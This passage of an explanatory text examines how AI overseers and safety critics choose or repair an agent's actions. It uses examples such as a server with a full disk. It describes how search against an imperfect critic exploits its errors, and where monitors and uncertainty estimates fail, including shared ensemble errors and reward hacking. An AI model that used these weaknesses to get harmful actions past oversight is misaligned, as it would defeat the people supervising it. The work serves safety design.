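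### Going a little beyond the data

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, try to make the critic more accurate just outside the recorded data instead of keeping the policy strictly inside it. The region they consider includes the convex hull of the data (all weighted averages of recorded situation-action pairs) and points within a fixed distance of the hull.

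Within this region, the difference between the critic's score for a new point and its score for the nearest recorded point is provably bounded. The proof relies on a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. The training method adds a small random change to a recorded action and trains the critic to score the changed action like the original.

On twelve sets of simulated robot data, the new method scored 70.7 on average, compared with 58.2 for TD3+BC, and took about the same time to train. (Dong and colleagues report a higher score for TD3+BC because they left out data from random policies.) In a separate test, TD3+BC's critic misjudged good actions that lay between or just beyond the recorded ones, while the new critic's estimates were mostly close to the true values.

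The guarantee limits how much the critic's scores can vary, but not how wrong they can be. The scores are accurate only if the true values also change smoothly. Suppose a record shows cars swerving left or right around a tree. Driving straight ahead is the average of the two, so it is inside the convex hull, but it hits the tree. Yao and colleagues leave actions far outside the hull as an open problem.

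Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* that an agent can also end up in a situation missing from its data because of an unfamiliar action, chance or an outside disturbance. Ordinary offline training doesn't teach it what to do there, so it may drift further from the data with each step.

One method makes small random changes to recorded situations and trains the policy to return to familiar, high-value ones. In tests on a simulated running robot, the trained policy stayed almost entirely within situations covered by the data, while TD3+BC often ended up in unfamiliar ones with very low values. An overseer should likewise consider what state a replacement action leaves the system in. A half-finished migration could be harder for the overseer to judge than either the old setup or the new one, even if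 each command that led to it was ordinary.

### Penalties that match the critic's error

The critic's average error on selected actions depends on how much selection has changed their probabilities. As in the regret bound for best-of-N, ε² is the critic's average squared error on unselected drafts and C measures coverage, but C now describes the overseer's own choices. It is the ratio of an action's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the selected actions. Huang and colleagues rely on an inequality of the form

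average error on selected actions ≤ √(C·ε²)

With no selection, C is 1. If ε is 0.1, the limit on the average error is 0.2 when C is 4 and 0.5 when C is 25. The limit for best-of-N has the same form, with N in place of C.

Under Huang and colleagues' definition, the chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so penalizing it limits C, which controls the critic's error. The KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it grows much more slowly when selection makes a rare action very common.

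In the disk example, best-of-14 had the same KL divergence, 1.71, as a rule that ran harmful commands 52% of the time. But C is about 7 for best-of-14 and 27 for the harmful rule. If a designer limited C to the value for best-of-14, no selection method could run harmful commands more than 26% of the time. That is half of what the KL limit allows, though still more than the 14% cap for best-of-14 itself.

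The difference also shows up when an overseer maximizes the score minus a penalty of β times the divergence. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 drafts score 0.5, and the other is a harmful command that the critic scores at 1. With β = 0.05, the policy with the KL penalty chooses the harmful command 96% of the time, while the policy with the chi-squared penalty chooses it about 1% of the time. The two penalties are nearly equal for small changes in probability, so the gap comes from how they penalize large ones.

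Huang and colleagues report that a KL penalty can fail to give the best achievable guarantee no matter how the designer sets β. The number of drafts needed to apply it by sampling can also grow exponentially with 1/β, and could reach hundreds of millions for β = 0.05. With the chi-squared penalty, the number grows roughly in proportion to 1/β.

### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism algorithm applies the chi-squared penalty when the system chooses an answer, without retraining the LLM. It needs only sampled drafts and their scores.

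1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the candidates is 1. This quantity is a candidate's weight.
3. Draw fresh candidates one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by (R − λ)/β, where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first candidate accepted. If none of N fresh candidates passes, return one more draw without selection.

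Suppose an LLM is equally likely to write any of five commands, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, the amounts by which scores exceed λ must add up to 5 × 0.2 = 1. Including all five commands would give λ = (2.7 − 1)/5 = 0.34, which is above the lowest score, so the command with that score gets a weight of zero. The other four give λ = (2.5 − 1)/4 = 0.375.

The top command exceeds this threshold by 0.625, and the excesses total 1, so its target probability is 62.5%. With β = 0.5, the excesses must total 2.5. All five commands now exceed the threshold, λ, which is 0.04. The top command exceeds it by 0.96, so its probability is 0.96/2.5, or 38.4%.

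| Score | No selection | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | Best-of-N with all five drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 14.4% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 18.4% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 22.4% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 38.4% | 62.5% | 100% |

The third step approximates these probabilities by sampling. With β = 0.2, it accepts the top command whenever that command is drawn. It accepts the command scoring 0.6 with probability 36%, the one scoring 0.5 with 20% and the one scoring 0.4 with 4%. It needs about three fresh draws on average. An overseer should change the fourth step to use the fallback action if no candidate passes, because an unselected command is a poor default for a safety component.

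### Why more samples do not break it

Best-of-N has one setting, N, which determines both how many candidates the overseer sees and how strongly it selects among them. InferenceTimePessimism controls selection strength with a separate setting, β, so N only affects how accurately the algorithm follows its target probabilities. If scores run from 0 to 1, those target probabilities make no action more than 1/β + 1 times as likely as it was before selection, however large N is. For β = 0.2, the limit is six times.

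In the example where one command in a thousand is harmful but overrated, best-of-N picks it 63% of the time with 1,000 drafts and almost always with 10,000. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.05 picks it about 1% of the time in both cases.

Once N is large enough, the guarantee, leaving out constants, is

regret ≲ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

C is again the coverage of the better policy's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same drafts and scores can improve on the first term by more than a constant factor. The second term is the loss from staying close to the LLM's ordinary drafts, and the third is the loss from the critic's errors. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal.

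N does not appear in the bound, so more drafts cannot make the guarantee worse. Actual results can still decline as N grows if they start out better than the guarantee, but they cannot fall below it.

The guarantee can be weak, however. With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, each term is 0.5, which makes the guarantee almost useless if true values run from 0 to 1. As with N, the practical way to set β is to try several values on candidates with known outcomes.

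In the full-disk example, suppose the critic scores useless commands 0.2, good ones 0.8 and harmful ones 1. With β = 0.13 and many drafts, InferenceTimePessimism would run a good command 93% of the time and a harmful one 6% of the time, compared with 83% and 13% for best-of-14. If one harmful command cancels out ten good ones, InferenceTimePessimism has an average value of 0.31, close to the 0.33 from picking at random among the top six of thirty drafts. The random pick is simpler, and it is a reasonable choice if the critic ranks commands well but the exact sizes of its scores mean little.

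Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on school math, advanced math, and multiple-choice questions in math and chemistry. In one set of tests, a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote the answers and four reward models scored them. InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-N with 8,192 answers per question in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, and was less than one percentage point behind in the other four. With the smallest reward model on school math, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%.

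Many of these differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also gives the new algorithm an advantage, because the researchers picked the best β for each combination but kept N fixed for best-of-N. A well-chosen N would have avoided some of the losses. The clearest benefit of the new algorithm is that a designer who sets β sensibly does not also have to find the right N. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gains were small because every answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N already does well in that case. These tests do not show how large the gain would be for shell commands.

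### What counts as close for commands and code

Distance is harder to measure between commands than between a robot's movements, because a single character can greatly change a command's effect. In a Unix shell, ending a command with ">> settings.txt" adds its output to the file, while "> settings.txt" erases the file's contents first. Conversely, two scripts with no line in common can do the same thing. Counting changed characters is therefore a poor measure of distance, and two commands have no useful average from which to build a convex hull.

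Alternatively, the overseer can consider how likely a trusted LLM would be to write the command in the same situation. Best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism do this implicitly if they draw their candidates from that LLM. If the task agent writes the candidates instead, the overseer can still calculate each one's probability under the trusted LLM.

Longer commands have lower raw probabilities, because an LLM writes in short pieces called tokens and the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If each token has a 90% probability, a 20-token command has a probability of 12% and a 60-token command 0.2%. Averaging over tokens removes this effect but can hide one very unlikely token in a long command, so the overseer should also check the least likely token. It should also add up the probabilities of commands that are written differently but have the same effect, or it will treat a common action as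 rare.

Likelihood measures how familiar an action is, but a familiar action can still be unsafe. The trusted model must also have the relevant facts, since a command that is normal on a test server may be dangerous on a live one.

Another option is a list of permitted tools. This resembles BEAR's limit on which actions are allowed, except that a person decides what goes on the list. The list is easy to enforce and does not depend on a critic. But a tool that runs any shell command permits almost everything, so the list has to specify what each tool may do as well as its name. A tool that can only compress files in the log directory permits far less than a general shell.

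A designer can also measure distance by consequences, such as how hard it would be to return the system to its present state. By this measure, moving a folder is closer to doing nothing than deleting it is, even if the two commands are equally common. A deletion becomes reversible if the overseer first takes a snapshot and checks that it can restore the folder from it. Some harms remain permanent even with a snapshot, such as the agent sending a file's contents to a stranger.

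Another measure is scope of effect, meaning how many files, accounts or machines an action would change and whether they belong to the task. The overseer can often measure this with a dry run, which lists the changes without making them. Scope can be misleading on its own, because changing one line in a password file may do more damage than deleting a thousand temporary files.

| Measure | Would it stop the deletion of "test-env-old"? | Main weakness |
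|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under a trusted model | Probably not, because the command looks routine | Familiar actions can be harmful |
| Permitted tools | Only if the tools cannot delete that directory | Broad tools permit almost anything |
| Reversibility | Yes, unless a snapshot covers the linked files too | It misses harms such as leaked data |
| Scope of effect | Yes, if the check follows links | Small changes can do great damage |

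A likelihood limit keeps replacements close to the actions the critic can judge, while limits on tools, reversibility and scope reduce the damage when the critic is wrong. An overseer for systems that can take irreversible actions needs both. It can first discard every candidate that breaks a fixed limit, then use the critic to choose among the familiar candidates that remain. The fixed limits should not depend on the critic's score, because a single mistake by the critic could then defeat both protections.

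Limits on scope and reversibility still depend on predicting what a command will do. On the server, another program could add a link inside the directory between the dry run and the deletion. The delete tool should therefore enforce the limit while it runs, by refusing to follow links out of the permitted directory.

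## Marking down actions the critic is unsure about

A limit on distance treats all unfamiliar actions alike, whether or not the critic is likely to be wrong about them. If the overseer has an estimate of how uncertain each score is, it can lower only the doubtful scores. Researchers call this pessimism. It makes a wider search safer, but the uncertainty estimates are usually learned too, so a hard enough search will find their mistakes as well.

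### Ranking by a low estimate

A pessimistic overseer ranks candidates by

score − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. On the server with the full disk, suppose deleting "test-env-old" scores 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.40, and compressing old logs scores 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05. With λ = 0 the overseer runs the deletion. With λ = 1 the deletion drops to 0.55 and the compression only to 0.75, so the overseer compresses the logs. The order changes when λ passes 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43.

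If every candidate had the same uncertainty, subtracting it would change no ranking. It would only push more candidates below the overseer's safety threshold.

The estimate should measure uncertainty due to the limits of what the critic has learned (epistemic uncertainty), not randomness in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty). A download over a bad connection may fail one time in ten, but its epistemic uncertainty is low if the critic can estimate that rate precisely. An odd script may do the same thing every time and still have high epistemic uncertainty because it is unlike anything in the critic's training data.

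*RewardUQ* (2026) lists the main ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models. The most common is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores vary. Another is to calculate how far a single model's parameters could vary given the data. A third is to train the model to predict a variance along with each score, which captures noise in the data more than missing data.

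### Why low estimates help

Suppose each candidate's true value V lies within u of its score S. Let a be the candidate with the highest S − u, and b the candidate that is really best. Then

V(a) ≥ S(a) − u(a) ≥ S(b) − u(b) ≥ V(b) − 2u(b)

The first and last steps use the assumption about u, and the middle step holds because the overseer picked a. The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best candidate. If that candidate is compressing the logs, the overseer loses at most 0.10, even if the pool also contains a thousand commands whose scores are extremely uncertain. An overseer that picked the deletion by its raw score could lose up to 0.30, because compressing the logs could be worth as much as 0.85 and the deletion as little as 0.55.

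Jin, Yang and Wang proved a version for agents that take many steps, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021). The agent's shortfall is at most

2 × the expected total uncertainty along the best policy's path

The recorded data therefore needs to cover only what a good policy would do, not every action an agent might try.

The proof requires the uncertainty estimates to hold for all candidates at once. If each estimate is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all thirty in a pool are right at once only about 74% of the time. With normally distributed errors, each margin must widen from about 2.6 to 3.6 standard deviations to restore 99% for the whole pool. A designer who lets the overseer consider more candidates should therefore raise λ.

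### Pessimism during training

Offline reinforcement learning builds pessimism into the critic, mainly to stop extrapolation error from spreading during training. The simplest way is to train several critics and use the lowest value:

Q_min = the smallest of Q₁, …, Q_K

Suppose three critics score one command 0.98, 0.95 and 0.50, and another 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum.

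Soffair and Katz also subtract a multiple of the critics' standard deviation σ, which makes the training target

reward + γ × (Q_min − α·σ)

On six simulated movement tasks, marking down actions the critic was unsure about raised the average returns of two standard algorithms by 18.5% and 18.8% at the best setting, α = 0.2. All four settings tested, from 0.1 to 1, improved returns to some degree. These agents could act while they learned, so the results are weaker evidence for a critic that learns from a fixed record.

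Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and others introduced in 2020, needs no uncertainty estimate. It adds a penalty to the critic's ordinary training error, averaged over the record:

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)

The sum runs over all possible actions a in situation s, so the first term is close to the highest score the critic gives any of them. Suppose the recorded action scores 5 and the only other action, which is missing from the record, scores 12. The penalty is about 7, and training can reduce it by lowering the score of 12. Once that score falls to 4, the penalty is 0.31.

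Other methods apply pessimism to a learned model that predicts what each action will do. They replace the predicted reward with

predicted reward − λ·u(s, a)

Bista describes one measure of u, the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction. If three models predict that a command will free 4, 5 and 6 gigabytes, u is 0.67. If they predict 5, 5 and 41, u is 288. MOReL, a method from 2020, instead ends the imagined sequence of actions with a large penalty when disagreement passes a cutoff.

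These methods retrain the critic or the model, so a designer who only prompts an LLM for scores can't use them. Conservative training also doesn't guarantee safe behavior later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training made reasoning models exploit errors in their reward more when they continued learning online.

### When a critic overestimates danger

Some safety critics estimate cost, such as the expected number of collisions, instead of safety. Pessimism then means overestimating the cost. Conservative safety critics do this during training so that an agent is less likely to mistake a dangerous action for a safe one.

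The inflated danger scores can make the critic less useful. Suppose three actions have true dangers of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a critic adds 0.9 to each and caps the results at 1, all three score 1. An overseer can still reject them, but can't tell which is the least dangerous.

Agents that learn from a critic have the same trouble, because they improve by following the slope of its estimates. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' estimates with the true costs in a task where a simulated car must reach a goal among hazards. The error in the slope was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. The conservative critic was better at separating safe areas from unsafe ones, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09. It would therefore suit an overseer that only blocks actions, but not one that has to find a better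 action nearby.

A critic that exaggerates danger doesn't reliably produce safer behavior. Agents with the conservative critic had higher average costs than agents with the ordinary one on four of the six tasks, though the results varied a lot between runs.

Bethell and colleagues' alternative applies extra pessimism mainly where the critic is uncertain and predicts an above-average cost. It then moves the estimates for the most uncertain examples towards those for similar examples that the critic is confident about. This cut the slope error to 0.10. In a task where the car presses buttons, the agent incurred 37% less cost and earned slightly more reward than an agent trained without a safety critic. However, its average cost was 6.01, above both the limit of 5 and the conservative critic's 5.57.

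### Caution: using surprise as the penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to best-of-N without retraining the reward model. In curiosity research, an agent trains a network to predict some feature of what it sees and gets a reward for visiting places where the prediction fails. The paper adapts this idea by using prediction failure as a penalty instead of a reward.

When a reward model reads an answer, its layers compute long lists of numbers that represent the text. Caution trains a small second network, the predictor, to produce the numbers from one of these layers. The training data is a set of typical answers from the LLM, with no labels for right and wrong. The predictor becomes accurate on answers like these and stays less accurate on unusual ones, so its squared error serves as the uncertainty:

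cautious score = reward model's score − λ × (prediction error)²

Calculating the penalty costs about as much as scoring the answer in the first place.

In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, a set of school math problems. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers at each method's best N and then at N = 512.

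| Questions | Reward model only | Prediction error only | Both (caution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N lost almost eight percentage points as the search grew, while caution lost 1.5. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is a relative figure that compares caution at its best N with ordinary best-of-N at N = 512. Caution was 9.6 points ahead with both at N = 512, and 3.3 points ahead with each at its best N. The second comparison is fairer for a designer who can tune N.

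On BigBench-Hard, performance still fell 7.5 points as the search grew, even with the caution penalty, because a penalty can't help when the critic's scores carry no useful information about the candidates. The reward model was so unreliable on these tasks that ignoring its scores and picking the most typical answer worked best.

Part of the improvement probably comes from penalizing unusual formatting, which is less general than detecting unreliable scores. The prompt told the model to put its final answer in a set format, and some answers with the right number didn't follow it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted solution first out of 1,000, while caution ranked it 996th. On another problem, caution ranked a short, correct and well-formatted solution first. Unusual formatting is an easy sign of a bad answer in math, but it wouldn't reveal a harmful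 shell command that is well formatted.

When the predictor learned to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%. Among predictors trained to match the reward model, those that matched it more closely did slightly worse at choosing answers, because they had also become accurate on unusual answers. A designer should therefore judge a predictor by the answers it helps select, not by its training error.

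### Caution or a distance penalty?

The paper argues that distance penalties, such as Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty, are too conservative because they discourage every departure from the LLM's ordinary answers equally, including departures towards better answers that the critic scores correctly. Caution penalizes only answers that look unusual to the reward model, so a rare answer with familiar features keeps its full score and can still be chosen. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, so the objection is not just rivalry between research groups.

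But the chi-squared penalty is guaranteed to limit the damage from any critic with a known average error, wherever the errors are, and caution has no such guarantee. Caution gives no protection if the critic is wrong about something familiar. The proof for caution assumes a simplified model in which the critic is exactly right about familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones. In that model, caution's advantage over best-of-N grows with √(log N).

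An overseer for a server needs protection from both kinds of error. In the GSM8K tests, adding the chi-squared penalty to caution gave results about as stable as caution alone, so combining them seems to do little harm. Limiting the number of candidates is even simpler and doesn't depend on the predictor.

### Treating ignorance as danger

A penalty on the final ranking comes too late if the critic learned its scores from false predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from camera images. Its training data never included a simulated car driving into a certain forbidden area. For this case, the model predicted that the car would jump out of the area to a safe place. A safety filter that learns from such predictions will rate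 driving in as harmless.

Their filter, UNISafe, trains an ensemble to predict the result of each step. It calculates how spread out the members' pooled prediction is and subtracts the average spread of their individual predictions. If the members all expect the same random outcome, the result is zero, so the measure picks up ignorance and not noise. The filter then gives each predicted situation the safety margin

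min(known margin, κ × (ε − u))

The known margin is negative for failures the model recognizes, u is the uncertainty, ε is a threshold and κ is a scaling factor. A situation therefore counts as a failure if the model recognizes it as one or if u exceeds ε. The filter learns its fallback policy from the same margins, so the policy learns to avoid both recognized failures and situations that are too uncertain.

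Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose a threshold with a known error rate. They measure the uncertainty in recorded runs the model has not trained on, then set ε high enough that most new runs of the same kind stay below it nearly all the time. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the filter misses a dangerous one, since nobody has a representative sample of situations missing from the data.

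UNISafe measures the uncertainty of the step rather than of the situation it leads to. This matters because an impossible step can end in an ordinary situation, as the car's jump does. In one test, a method that looked only at how familiar the predicted situation was recognized 56% of unsafe states, compared with 95% for UNISafe. An overseer that predicts the effects of shell commands could make the same mistake. For example, it might predict that the disk will have free space and all projects will be intact, which is a familiar result, even though it is uncertain whether the command will produce it.

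In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the outcomes over 1,000 random starts. COMBO is a variant of conservative Q-learning that uses a learned model.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
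| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| World model, no uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, ignorance and noise mixed | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

COMBO, a generally conservative method, intervened on more than half the actions but failed as often as using no filter. Marking down actions with uncertain predictions reduced failures by a third compared with the same filter without uncertainty. The last variant, which also marked down actions for ordinary randomness, failed slightly less often still, but this extra caution left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

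### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

A pessimistic overseer selects for low estimated uncertainty as well as high scores. The most dangerous candidate is therefore an action that the critic overrates and whose uncertainty is underestimated.

In the disk example, 1% of drafts are harmful and the critic ranks them above all the others. Suppose the uncertainty estimate catches nine in ten of the harmful drafts. With 30 drafts, the chance of running a harmful command then falls from 26% to 3%, but with 300 drafts it is back at 26%. An estimate this good therefore allows only ten times as many drafts for the same risk.

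The misses may not be random, either. Deleting "test-env-old" lost to compressing the logs only because its uncertainty was 0.40. If the critics had all learned from servers without links, they would agree that deleting an old test directory is safe. With an uncertainty of 0.05, the deletion would win at every λ.

An ensemble measures only the errors its members don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that shared errors survive averaging and that search can still exploit them. Suppose each critic's errors have a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two critics is 0.5. The average of M critics has an error variance of

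0.5 + 0.5/M

Five critics reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5. Earlier studies that the paper discusses found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before they learn to score answers. Five copies of one model with slightly different training would therefore be a poor choice.

The paper also separates out errors that raise the scores of all answers to a question by the same amount. These don't affect which answer best-of-N picks, because the ranking stays the same. But an overseer also compares the winner's score with a fixed safety threshold, so it may let a bad command through if all the scores are too high.

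Disagreement is also least informative where an overseer needs it most. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that cases with more ensemble disagreement tended to have larger prediction errors near the training data, but that disagreement became a worse guide further away. Adding information about how close each case was to the training data made the ranking of errors worse on new kinds of cases in both comparisons Vakalis ran.

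Over long plans, ensemble disagreement can also fail to reveal prediction errors. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained world models on four simulated control tasks and had them predict 50 steps ahead. From unfamiliar starting points, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the normal level, while the predictions kept getting further from what the simulator did. The predictions had drifted towards familiar situations, where the ensemble members agreed. The predicted rewards were also too high.

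An overseer should judge a plan by the highest uncertainty at any step. If it checks only the end of the plan, or averages uncertainty over all the steps, it could miss the one step where the prediction went wrong. Even the highest uncertainty isn't enough for plans that start somewhere familiar. Berger and colleagues found that errors grew in those plans too, while disagreement stayed low throughout. Predictions stayed accurate when the model received a new observation at each step, which is a good reason to run one command and look at the result before choosing the next.

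### Using errors the overseer can see

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) replaces the ensemble's disagreement with the difference between the world model's prediction and what the cameras then recorded. In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The difference between prediction and observation rose as soon as the car started to slip.

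Their filter uses recent gaps to set a radius r around the next predicted situation. It then takes the worst safety value within that radius:

cautious value = min V(z), over all z within r of the prediction

Here V(z) is the ordinary safety value of situation z. When predictions have been accurate, r is small and the filter rarely interferes. Prediction errors increase r, up to a limit that comes from held-out runs. At the start, before any errors have been measured, the filter sets r to that limit.

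Cao and Bansal ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, half of which had ended in failure, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the world model received old camera images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

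In a simulation where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter finished the task more often than UNISafe and had far fewer failures than the two filters that ignored ensemble disagreement. Neither approach is clearly safer in every setting.

The new filter is reactive, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, so it can help only if early errors are harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a car that has begun to slip, but it fails if the overseer's first wrong prediction is about a command that deletes the only backup. On a server, the overseer would have to learn from dry runs and reversible commands. If it predicted that clearing the package cache would free two gigabytes and the command freed only fifty megabytes, it should trust its other predictions less.

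### When every candidate scores badly

The highest-ranked candidate may still be bad, because all the candidates may be bad. The overseer should therefore run a replacement only if the replacement's low estimate is above both a fixed safety threshold and the low estimate for the fallback action. People can test the fallback thoroughly in advance, so the critic's uncertainty about it should be small.

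If no candidate passes, the overseer should not keep drawing until one does, for the same reason that a satisficer needs a limit on its drafts. Any further draws should count towards the original limit on N. Lowering λ until a candidate passes is worse, because it removes the protection when the critic is most uncertain.

The overseer's next step depends on why the candidates failed. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and λ is 1. A command that scores 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.40 and one that scores 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05 both come out at 0.55. The first might be fine, and a dry run or a read-only check of the directory could safely show whether it is. The overseer can then score it again. The second is known to be mediocre, so more information probably won't help, and the overseer needs a better source of candidates or a person's advice.

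On the server, the overseer should run any safe checks it can. If no candidate passes after that, it should ask the administrator. Its message should list the best candidates and show whether each had a low score or an uncertain one, because an administrator who knows what "test-env-old" contains can resolve the uncertainty in seconds.

A system with no safe default, such as a moving car, can't wait for advice. UNISafe hands control to its fallback policy while the predicted safety value is still slightly above zero, when the policy should still be able to avoid a failure. This assumes the system started somewhere safe and familiar. If it is already outside the situations its models were trained on, the uncertainty estimates are unreliable too, and the overseer should use a recovery procedure people have tested instead of searching for the action with the least bad score.

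## Building a limited corrector into an LLM agent

When an overseer rejects an LLM agent's command, either the overseer or the agent can write the next one. On the server with the full disk, the overseer might compress the old logs itself, or it might tell the agent that the folder holds backups and let the agent try again. Both designs search against the critic, because retries also select for commands the critic approves.

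### When the overseer writes the replacement

Pandya and colleagues built an overseer called ReGuard that chooses replacement actions itself. They trained a small language model, with one billion parameters, to estimate a safety value function:

V = max over policies of (min over time of the margin)

The margin is the distance to failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. V is the smallest margin the system will reach if it does its best to avoid failure. For a car, V is 1 if perfect steering would miss the obstacle by one meter, and negative if even perfect steering would hit it. An action's score is the smaller of the margin right after the action and the expected V from then on.

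During training, ReGuard picks the token with the highest safety score, except when it explores at random. It can choose only from the most likely tokens that make up 90% of the base model's probability, because a search over the whole vocabulary would probably produce gibberish. Pandya and colleagues decided against the usual KL penalty for drifting from the base model because ReGuard treats a negative score as unsafe, and a penalty mixed into the scores could move that boundary.

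In a test, ReGuard steered a simulated car that had to pass two obstacles without leaving the track. It received a written description of the scene and answered a multiple-choice question at each step: steer left, steer right or go straight. It drove the whole way instead of stepping in only when another agent made a mistake.

| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained with direct access to the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
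| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A policy trained on an LLM judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard did far better than the policy trained on an LLM's safety judgments, and came fairly close to the one that knew the car's true state. Because it had only three options at each step, it also had little opportunity to find strange actions that its critic overrated.

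Even so, the critic overestimated ReGuard's ability to recover. Pandya and colleagues ran actions the critic had judged and checked whether ReGuard could then keep the car safe. The critic had approved 99% of the actions from which ReGuard recovered, but also 44% of those from which it failed to recover.

The critic was much better at judging whether the best recovery policy could still keep the car safe. It wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions from which that policy could have recovered. ReGuard fell short of that policy, so an overseer that relies on these scores will sometimes step in too late. A designer can raise the threshold so that the overseer steps in earlier, or simulate the actual recovery policy, as model predictive shielding does. On a server, the equivalent of that simulation is testing that a backup restores before approving a deletion, rather than only checking that the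 backup exists.

The monitor and the recovery policy also have to suit each other. Pandya and colleagues paired a good recovery policy with a monitor that had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Success hardly improved, because the monitor raised the alarm too late for the recovery policy to steer away.

### Blending safety with ordinary language

An overseer that writes sentences or commands needs to keep them coherent. For a test in which ReGuard advised a driver in words, Pandya and colleagues blended its safety scores with the base model's scores. The driving results above did not use this blend. The chance of each next token is proportional to

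exp((base score + β × safety score) / T)

T is the sampling temperature, set to 1, and β sets the search strength. With β = 0, the overseer writes exactly as the base model would. As β grows, the overseer more often picks the token the critic rates safest.

They set β to 38, partly because the base model's scores were much larger than the safety scores. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the base model, but one has a safety score 0.1 higher. That token becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 10, and 45 times as likely with β = 38.

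With T = 1, this blend gives the same probabilities as maximizing the safety score minus a KL penalty with weight 1/β, so, like that penalty, it protects poorly against rare, badly overrated options. The rule that excludes unlikely tokens protects against them better than a moderate β does.

In the advice test, a language model played the driver, and ReGuard was given the correct steering choice and only had to word the advice. It gave advice on 62% of steps. The share of drives that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With another simulated driver that followed only urgent-sounding advice, ReGuard stressed the danger and put its instruction in capitals. Urgency was appropriate there, but an overseer that selects its messages by how well they work could also learn to alarm an administrator who should weigh the options calmly.

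### Repairs that a computer can prove

The overseer does not need a learned critic if the designer can write the safety rules down exactly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes rules written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. When a tool call breaks a rule, Lean searches a finite set of edits for one that satisfies every rule and preserves the user's intent. Suppose an account has spent 60 of its budget of 100. If the agent proposes to spend 70 more, Lean can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller purchase.

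This search cannot pick an edit that was mistakenly scored as obeying the rules, however many edits it considers, because Lean proves that the repaired call obeys them. But the rules may be incomplete. For example, a rule against deleting files in the backup folder would not stop the deletion of "test-env-old" if nobody had thought about links. Someone also has to define which edits preserve the user's intent, which is easy when the edit changes a sum of money but hard when it changes a shell script.

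### When the task agent revises

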